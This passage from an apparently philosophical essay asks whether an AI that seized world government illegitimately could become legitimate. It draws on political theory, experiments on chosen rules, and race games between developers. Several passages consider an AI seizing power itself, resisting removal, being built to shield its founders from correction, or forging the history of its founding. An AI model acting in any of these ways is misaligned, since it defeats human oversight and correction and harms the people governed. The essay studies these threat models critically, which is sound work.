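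This is because, she argues, people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. She says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if the dean appointed the candidate she preferred. People in the second world may likewise object that somebody else chose their government, even if it is exactly the one they would have chosen.

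Not everyone cares how a government came to power. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. She concedes that if most people felt that way, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker. An AI that ran everything smoothly might lead many people to feel the same way.

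She also does not think that a bad origin settles the matter. She holds that colonies had a claim to independence because continuing to rule them was wrong, "regardless of how that association was initially established". She asks whether a state now protects basic rights and whether most of its people willingly support their political life together, while free to form and express other views. She thinks Hawaii had met these conditions by the time of its statehood vote, although that ballot did not offer independence. If people in both worlds supported their AI equally freely, her theory would treat the two AIs alike.

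The past matters again when some people do not support the state. Stilz compares them to the wife of a former alcoholic who is now sober, loving and sorry. She may reasonably be unable to feel at home in the marriage and want to leave. Similarly, a group with a history of oppression that still cannot accept its state has a stronger claim to separate than an equally unhappy group with a good history. The second group may have to bear greater burdens if it leaves.

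This gives one answer to the question about the two AIs. If a region of the first world wanted to leave the AI's rule, the other regions could reasonably ask it to wait or to pay its share of common debts. The same region in the second world would have better grounds for refusing either request.

The vote in the first world may also have created promises. If the countries agreed to give two years' notice before withdrawing, and to let the AI finish a fixed term unless it misbehaved, they still owe that to one another in year 30, and perhaps to the AI, if an AI can be owed anything. The countries in the second world made no promises, but they could easily remove this difference by signing the same treaty tomorrow.

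An AI's founding might even matter more than an ordinary state's. On Stilz's account, citizens make a state theirs by sustaining it every day as they obey its laws, pay taxes and cooperate with officials. A governing AI might need very little of this, so the founding vote could be the main thing people in the first world ever did to make the government their own. Even so, someone born in year 5 had no part in founding either government.

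### Belonging to whoever is good for it

Richard Arneson, who thinks democracy is legitimate only where it produces better results than the alternatives, would consider the two AIs equally legitimate. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) begins with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge awards a child to the servant who raised him instead of the mother who left him behind. If political power works the same way, it belongs to whoever will use it best, and in the test both AIs use it equally well.

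Suppose a woman wakes from a long coma in year 30 and does not know which world she is in. She has to decide whether to stop at red lights, pay her taxes and obey a quarantine order. She does not seem to need to know the AI's history first, since her obedience protects the same people in either world.

Arneson's argument works for red lights, but many present rights depend on the past. Two people might make equally good tenants, but only the one who signed the lease may move in. Similarly, A. John Simmons holds that a right to rule requires a transaction between ruler and subject. Arneson could reply that we respect leases because life goes better when people can rely on them. That may be right, but then the past still matters, because rules that take account of it have good effects. He would have to show that a rule of ignoring how rulers gained power would also work well.

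The play is also more favorable to his view than the test is, because the servant rescued an abandoned child. If she had snatched him from a mother who was looking after him, most audiences would hesitate to let her keep him, however good she was for him.

However, reactions to the test may not be trustworthy, because it is hard to believe that a usurper has good values even when that is stipulated. Someone who feels uneasy in the second world may be reacting to the AI's values after all, because they still imagine an AI that could turn on people, just as readers of the Libyan example know what real annexations have been like.

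A fair route does not guarantee a good ruler either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses a scenario in which AIs gain legal rights and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political power. He would still call this a bad takeover if their goals were so alien that the future had very little value. He also counts a takeover as bad if the AIs break laws or use violence, even if the future goes well, though he is open to reserving the term for takeovers of this uncooperative kind. Arneson can agree with the first judgment, because an appointed AI with worthless aims would be a terrible ruler, but the second implies that good results do not excuse the route.

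### Rules that people choose for themselves

Some experiments keep a rule the same and change only where it came from. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports one in which 276 Brown University students played a game in groups of four, paired with a different member at random after each round. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's points from 60 to 48. A computer then either counted the votes or ignored them and decided at random, and it told the students which it had done.

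The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same rule. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if the group's vote had introduced it, but only 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. A fair vote made the rule's supporters more cooperative but at first had no effect on its opponents, which suggests that people who voted against the AI in the first world might behave much like their counterparts in the second. In some later rounds the opponents also cooperated more under a fine the group had chosen, partly because their partners were more cooperative.

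A vote also tells people what others want, and this alone might make them more willing to cooperate. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions in which some students under an imposed fine learned that at least two of their group's four members had voted for it. Of the fine's supporters who were told this, 62.5 per cent cooperated. Knowing how others had voted therefore seemed to account for only about a fifth of the original gap.

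The effect may not extend very far. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to whole states. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei found the effect again when they reanalysed the 2010 data with a new method, but not in a new experiment where people's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule together helps mainly when people have to rely on one another. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) found that groups of uncooperative people reached high levels of cooperation under an imposed system of monitoring and punishment, but not when they could vote on how to develop the system.

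None of these experiments involved anything like a usurper. A computer that ignores your vote at random has not decided that your opinion doesn't count, so the students had less to resent than people in the second world would.

*Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) reports an experiment in which an authority could punish one member of a group for how much he contributed to a common pot, and the others could then help or hinder the authority. The researchers varied how the authority earned its pay and how openly it acted, but not how it gained its position. When people could see what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help one on a fixed salary than one that profited from the penalties. Less openness reduced support only for the salaried authority. Support can therefore change a good deal even when a ruler's origin stays the same.

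Even strong evidence that a government's origin affects how people behave would not show that origin matters in itself. If people cooperate more under a government they chose, Arneson can count the extra cooperation as one of that government's good effects. To test his view, we would have to suppose that people cooperate equally well whether or not they chose their government, and then ask whether anything is still wrong with the government they didn't choose.

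The students were also responding to what the computer told them. If it had falsely told them that their votes had decided the matter, they would presumably have cooperated just as much. Similarly, an AI that forged the history of its founding might win as much cooperation as a real vote brings, without having given anyone a say. An experiment that found no effect would not prove that origin is unimportant either, because people can be wronged without behaving differently.

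### Debts that do not settle who rules

On a middle view, the founding leaves obligations but does not decide who may rule now. Somebody has to acknowledge that the seizure was wrong, make reparation to the people it wronged, and punish those responsible. The sober husband owes his wife an apology whether or not she stays, and his apology does not oblige her to stay. Similarly, the AI would not gain a right to rule by meeting its obligations, or lose that right just because it still had them.

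In the version where the executives seized power, they owe most of the redress, and a good AI would hand over the evidence and let the courts deal with them. It is harder to see how anyone would get redress if the AI seized power itself, because the AI would then owe it while also being the ruler and the judge.

Acknowledgement is the easiest obligation for such a ruler to meet. It could admit that people had been entitled to refuse its rule, and include this admission in schoolbooks. But people would need to be free to say that the admission was inadequate, and to publish their own account of what happened.

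An AI that seized the whole world would have little that it did not take from people or collect from them in taxes, so any money it paid its victims in reparation would be their own. Ordinary states have this problem too, but their taxpayers include many people who were unaffected by the wrong. Giving up power may be the only form of reparation that takes anything from the AI itself. It could give the governments it overthrew a veto over some of its decisions, or let any region leave on easy terms. Stilz argues that a state already has a duty to negotiate with people who persistently reject it and to find an arrangement that they can more willingly accept.

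Punishment is the hardest. If the AI fined itself, it would move money between its own accounts. If it appointed the court, it would control the process that cleared its name. Li objects to this same control in states that annex their neighbours. People could set up their own tribunal, but its judgments would bind the AI only if somebody could enforce them.

In the test, people could make the AI meet its obligations by telling it to obey the tribunal or lose office, so the middle answer works there. In the running case, before the AI has given up any power, it would meet only the obligations it chose to meet. Someone who thinks the founding leaves real obligations therefore has a reason to want the AI to be removable, even if she would be happy for it to keep governing.

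The debts may also affect who rules. Many countries bar people convicted of electoral fraud from holding office, and a tribunal might impose the same penalty on the AI. People would then lose a good government for the sake of justice, so they might sensibly decide against the penalty or delay it until they had a replacement. If they did impose it, the usurping AI would have no grounds for complaint, whereas the AI in the first world might have some if people dismissed it halfway through the term they had promised it.

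## Whether accepting such a ruler later would reward racing to install one

If an AI that took power illegitimately is governing well thirty years later, keeping it in office may be the best choice people have. But if developers expect from the start that people will accept any AI that governs well, they have a reason to install theirs before anybody else does.

Li sees this moral hazard in annexation, and adds that it would tempt even a state that could not yet govern the land well. Likewise, a developer whose AI was not ready to run the world would still be tempted if it believed it could improve the AI after the takeover, and thirty years would give it a long time to do so.

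The philosopher Timothy Waligore raises the same worry about settlers on Indigenous land. He accepts that some changes in circumstances may end a historical right to live somewhere. But he thinks a theory of justice should avoid giving people a reason to settle unjustly in the hope that their occupation will become legitimate. Margaret Moore tried to remove that reason by designing institutions that change what settlers can expect. Waligore argues that this fails and still favours the settlers' expectations over those of the people they displaced.

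Such expectations helped defeat a claim to sovereignty in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Oneida could not revive their sovereignty over land they had lost two centuries earlier and had recently bought back, partly because people had long relied on New York's rule there.

Waldron replies that we should not pretend his supersession thesis is false just to discourage wrongdoers. That is fair if the question is whether the thesis is true. But people also have to decide which rules to announce and enforce, and they can reasonably judge a rule by what it encourages. Waligore suggests that a claim may lie dormant instead of disappearing. If the displaced people's claim revives once circumstances allow, a usurper can hope to rule for a long time but not to gain a permanent right to rule.

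### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers can each launch a governing AI now or wait until people authorise one. In this invented example, each gets 6 points if both wait and 5 if both launch. If only one launches, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

Each developer does better by launching, whatever its rival does. Launching gets it 10 instead of 6 if the rival waits, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival launches. So both launch and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had waited.

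If people are certain to refuse any AI that took power without authority, a developer that launches alone gets only 2, for the time before the refusal takes effect, and two that launch get 1 each. Each developer now does best by waiting if its rival waits, but it still does best by launching if its rival launches, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Two developers that distrust each other may therefore race anyway.

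In practice, nobody could be certain of refusal. If it happens with probability q, a developer that launches alone can expect 10 − 8q points. For this to be less than the 6 points it would get if both developers waited, q must be above 0.5. If both launch, each can expect 5 − 4q. A developer that thinks its rival will wait with probability p can therefore expect 6p from waiting and (5 − 4q)(1 + p) from launching.

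| Chance that people refuse | Expected payoff from launching alone | Expected payoff if both launch | When waiting is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | Never |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | Never, though it ties if the rival is certain to wait |
| 60% | 5.2 | 2.6 | If the rival is at least 77% likely to wait |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | If the rival is more than 50% likely to wait |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | If the rival is more than 20% likely to wait |

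A threat of refusal therefore helps only if it is fairly likely to be carried out, and beyond that point it partly makes up for a lack of trust between the developers.

### Why the threat is weak

The people who would have to carry out the threat to dismiss the AI live in year 30. By then the AI governs well, they depend on it for food and medicine, and dismissing it would make most of them worse off. A developer can foresee this and conclude that people will accept its AI. Game theorists would say the threat is not credible, because people would not want to carry it out when the time came.

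The better the AI governs, the more people lose by refusing it. A defender of the AI might welcome this, since only developers of good AIs could then count on acceptance. But developers have to decide whether to launch before they know how their AI will govern, and the most confident ones may be the worst judges. Even a developer that was wrong might not face refusal, since people might be unable to remove a bad AI.

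Refusing to accept an AI's rule thirty years after it took power can influence the race that produced it only if the developers believed, before the race ended, that people would refuse. Punishing a burglar may discourage other burglars, but if one AI governs the whole world, there may be no other developer left to discourage. Refusal might still deter a faction that hoped to replace the AI with one of its own.

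So people would have to commit in advance to rejecting any governing AI that took power illegitimately. Li objects to a flat rule against conquest because it would reopen settled borders. That objection is weak against a similar rule for governing AIs, because no AI has taken over the world yet. A rule adopted now would not reopen anything already settled, though it would be hard to get anyone to stick to it.

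### Refusing from outside

Governments have tried to make this kind of refusal credible. After Japan occupied Manchuria, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise changes made by breaking the 1928 treaty against war. The League of Nations adopted a similar policy that March. Japan set up a puppet state anyway, and left the League after its members condemned the occupation. The puppet state lasted until the Soviet army overran it in 1945.

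The United States applied the same policy to the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states for half a century. It could sustain the policy because Americans did not live under Soviet rule and lost little by refusing to recognise the annexation. Outsiders can keep a promise of refusal that would be very hard for the governed to keep, but there would be no outsiders if an AI ruled the whole world.

The African Union has a more precise rule. It suspends governments that take power unconstitutionally, and article 25 of its 2007 charter on democracy bars those responsible from standing in the elections that restore democracy. This directly addresses the problem in the game, because a coup leader who cannot stand cannot turn his coup into an elected presidency.

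The policy has worked at least once, though only temporarily. Andry Rajoelina took power in Madagascar with the army's help in 2009, and under foreign pressure an electoral court kept him off the ballot in 2013. But a candidate he supported won that election, and Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018. Soldiers overthrew him in October 2025.

The African Union has relented elsewhere. It readmitted Egypt in June 2014, weeks after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi won a presidential election. Sisi had led the overthrow of an elected president in 2013.

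In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo in August 2023, and the African Union suspended the country the next day. About 92 per cent of voters approved a new constitution in November 2024. Oligui won the presidential election of April 2025 with about 95 per cent of the vote, and the African Union lifted its sanctions before the end of the month.

In Guinea, Mamadi Doumbouya took power in September 2021 and promised not to stand in the elections that would follow. The junta's transitional charter also barred him from standing. In September 2025 about 89 per cent of voters approved a constitution without that bar, and in December he won the presidency with about 87 per cent while his main rivals were in exile or off the ballot. The sanctions on Guinea ended after the election.

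Support in both votes was close to the AI's 90 per cent. Officials who readmit a country after such a vote can say that its people have made their choice and that further sanctions would hurt them, and each time they may be right. But the next officer who considers a coup learns that his government will probably be readmitted if it wins a large enough majority.

Rules against coups may still deter some officers, though nobody can count those who considered a coup and decided against it. Goemans thinks that pressure from Western aid donors deterred some coups after the Cold War. But between August 2020 and the end of 2025, soldiers took power in nine African countries, all after article 25 had come into force. There might have been even more coups without the article, but these suggest that a rule people expect to see waived is a weak deterrent.

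Sanctions that people do enforce can harm the wrong people. After the 2023 coup in Niger, neighbouring states closed their borders and Nigeria stopped supplying the country with electricity. The generals stayed in power, and in February 2024 the regional bloc lifted most of its sanctions, citing the humanitarian situation. Switching off a governing AI to punish its founders would harm the people it governs on a far larger scale.

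### What developers are racing for

How much a rule of refusal could change developers' behavior depends on how strongly the prize for coming first motivates them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus caution, wins. The winner's AI then either succeeds or causes a disaster, and success is more likely the more careful the winner was.

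Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to measure how much worse it is for a team if another team succeeds instead. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. Enmity would tend to rise if teams expected people to accept the winner's rule, because the losers would then expect to live under somebody else's AI for good.

The following table applies their formulas to two teams when differences in capability matter as much as differences in caution.

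| What the teams know about capability | Risk of disaster if enmity is 1 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every row, but the large reduction in the first row is probably unattainable because real developers know something about their own capability. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk at an enmity of 1 is 80 per cent.

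*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect of the prize itself. It models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would serve them all best, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance. Removing the contest for commercial leadership before the other causes of racing eliminates more than nine-tenths of that gap in risk. Averaged over the different orders in which the causes could be removed, the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap.

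These figures partly reflect how Gan built the model. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario, and made competition intense enough to produce the racing he had assumed. The prize in his model is commercial leadership, not the right to rule. Still, he gives a reason to think that a smaller prize would slow the race more than warnings about the danger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker conclusion about such warnings. If a failed AI would ruin everyone, a developer suffers the ruin whether it or its rival launches the AI, so the size of the ruin does not affect its decision about whether to go first. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. The argument is much weaker without that assumption, which a rule of refusal is meant to make false.

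Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe launches and having them share the prize. Sharing has an advantage over refusal in the two-developer game. Suppose a lone launcher had to give half of its 10 points to the developer that waited. A developer that launched alone would then keep 5 points, less than the 6 it would get if both waited. If its rival launched, it would get 5 whether it launched or waited. So it could never gain by launching, however little it trusted its rival. But somebody would have to make the winner share, and an AI that ruled the world could refuse to share.

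Trust also depends on what developers can see of each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research catches up. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, as in the game when refusal is likely. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because a secret project can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

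People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The developer most tempted to seize power might therefore be the one about to lose the race.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

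Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, one company's promise to slow down also achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Both points suggest that developers' good intentions will not remove the incentive to be first.

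### A founder who expects catastrophe

Some founders might race out of fear of a rival rather than for a prize. Suppose a developer believes that its rival's AI would kill everyone. In the game, change this developer's payoff when only the rival launches from 0 to −100, and keep the other payoffs the same. Even if people were certain to refuse its own AI, the developer would still do better by launching unless it was more than 96 per cent sure that the rival would wait.

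AI safety researchers have discussed such a plan, which they call a pivotal act. The first developer with a safe and very powerful AI would use it to shut down every other project by force, for example by destroying their computers. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending to do this is dangerous, because other developers would fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder. The developer's own staff would come to distrust one another, and if they built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

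Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that, because someone may need to stop dangerous projects, the developer must do it alone. A developer could instead show outsiders what its systems can do and persuade governments to act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues that a process shared among many institutions would be safer than one company planning to do everything itself, because of how other companies and armed forces would react. He admits that a shared process would be very hard to coordinate.

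The usual reply is that one determined developer is much more likely to succeed than many governments, which have often failed to stop other dangerous research. If so, the harm Critch describes might be worth risking. But a developer's belief that everyone else will fail also helps make it race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for racing to build AI with human-level general abilities assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be, and that winning would bring a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that worry about a rival gaining such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Two developers could each see the other's preparations as proof that a pivotal act was necessary.

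Refusing to accept the AI's rule probably would not stop someone sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe, but it can be aimed at developers with other motives. People could announce in advance that they might excuse a seizure of power that prevented a catastrophe, but would not accept any rule that continued after the danger had passed. A developer that only wanted to prevent the catastrophe would lose little under this policy, while one that used the emergency as an excuse would lose most of what it wanted. The policy resembles the Fijian court's distinction between restoring order and abolishing the constitution. Somebody other than the developer would still have to decide when the danger was over.

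### Keeping the system without its founders

If refusal harms the governed, they could try to punish the founders without giving up the AI. They would keep the AI's hospitals, laws and perhaps its government, but confiscate the founders' shares, bar them from office and put them on trial. The governed would lose little, so developers would have more reason to believe the threat. Article 25 tries to do roughly the same for coups by allowing elections to go ahead without the people who carried out the coup.

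The plan works only if the founders no longer control the AI. If it still obeys them in year 30, they can order it to protect them, and no court can confiscate anything. The harsher the penalty founders expect at trial, the more reason they have to stay in control. They might demand immunity before giving it up, as General Djibo did in Niger, or even build the AI to defend them from the start, which would make it harder for anyone to correct. A lighter penalty, such as losing their profits but not their freedom, might therefore do more good overall.

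Losing profit and office would also matter little to founders who mainly wanted their AI to run the world according to their values. Suppose that in the game, 4 of a lone launcher's 10 points come from wealth and office, and 6 from seeing its system in charge. If people take away the 4, launching alone is worth 6 points, the same as waiting. If only 3 points come from wealth and office, launching alone is still worth 7 after people take those away. To deter such founders, people would also need to be free to change the AI's aims, which in some cases would be the aims that had made it govern well.

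### When the AI is the founder

If the AI seized power on its own, it is the founder, so people cannot bar the founder and keep the AI in office. They could still deny it the office it seized without giving up everything it provided, by keeping most of its laws and having it, or a copy of it, run services under elected governments.

It is unclear what an AI would count as a loss. It might not care about money, and losing office would hurt it only if it wanted power for its own sake or still needed power to achieve its aims. If people replaced it with a new system that had the same values, it might regard its takeover as a complete success. The threat of replacement by a system with different values might deter an AI from seizing power, but carrying out that threat would mean giving up the values behind the ruler's good record, and people might have to judge its successor from scratch.

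The AI would also have to believe, before the takeover, that people could remove it later. An AI strong enough to seize the world might reasonably doubt that. If so, no announcement about year 30 would deter it, and only measures that kept it from taking power would help.

The AI's developer might be easier to influence. Even if nobody at the company ordered the takeover, people there decided how carefully to test the AI and how much access to give it. They would have more reason to be careful if they knew in advance that the company would lose its profits from any system that seized power, however well that system later governed. This is close to the liability that Tan proposes, and it would work best if an independent fund held the money before the AI was switched on. But an AI that took over the world could seize the fund as well, so even this penalty would depend on whether the AI was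 willing to let people collect it.
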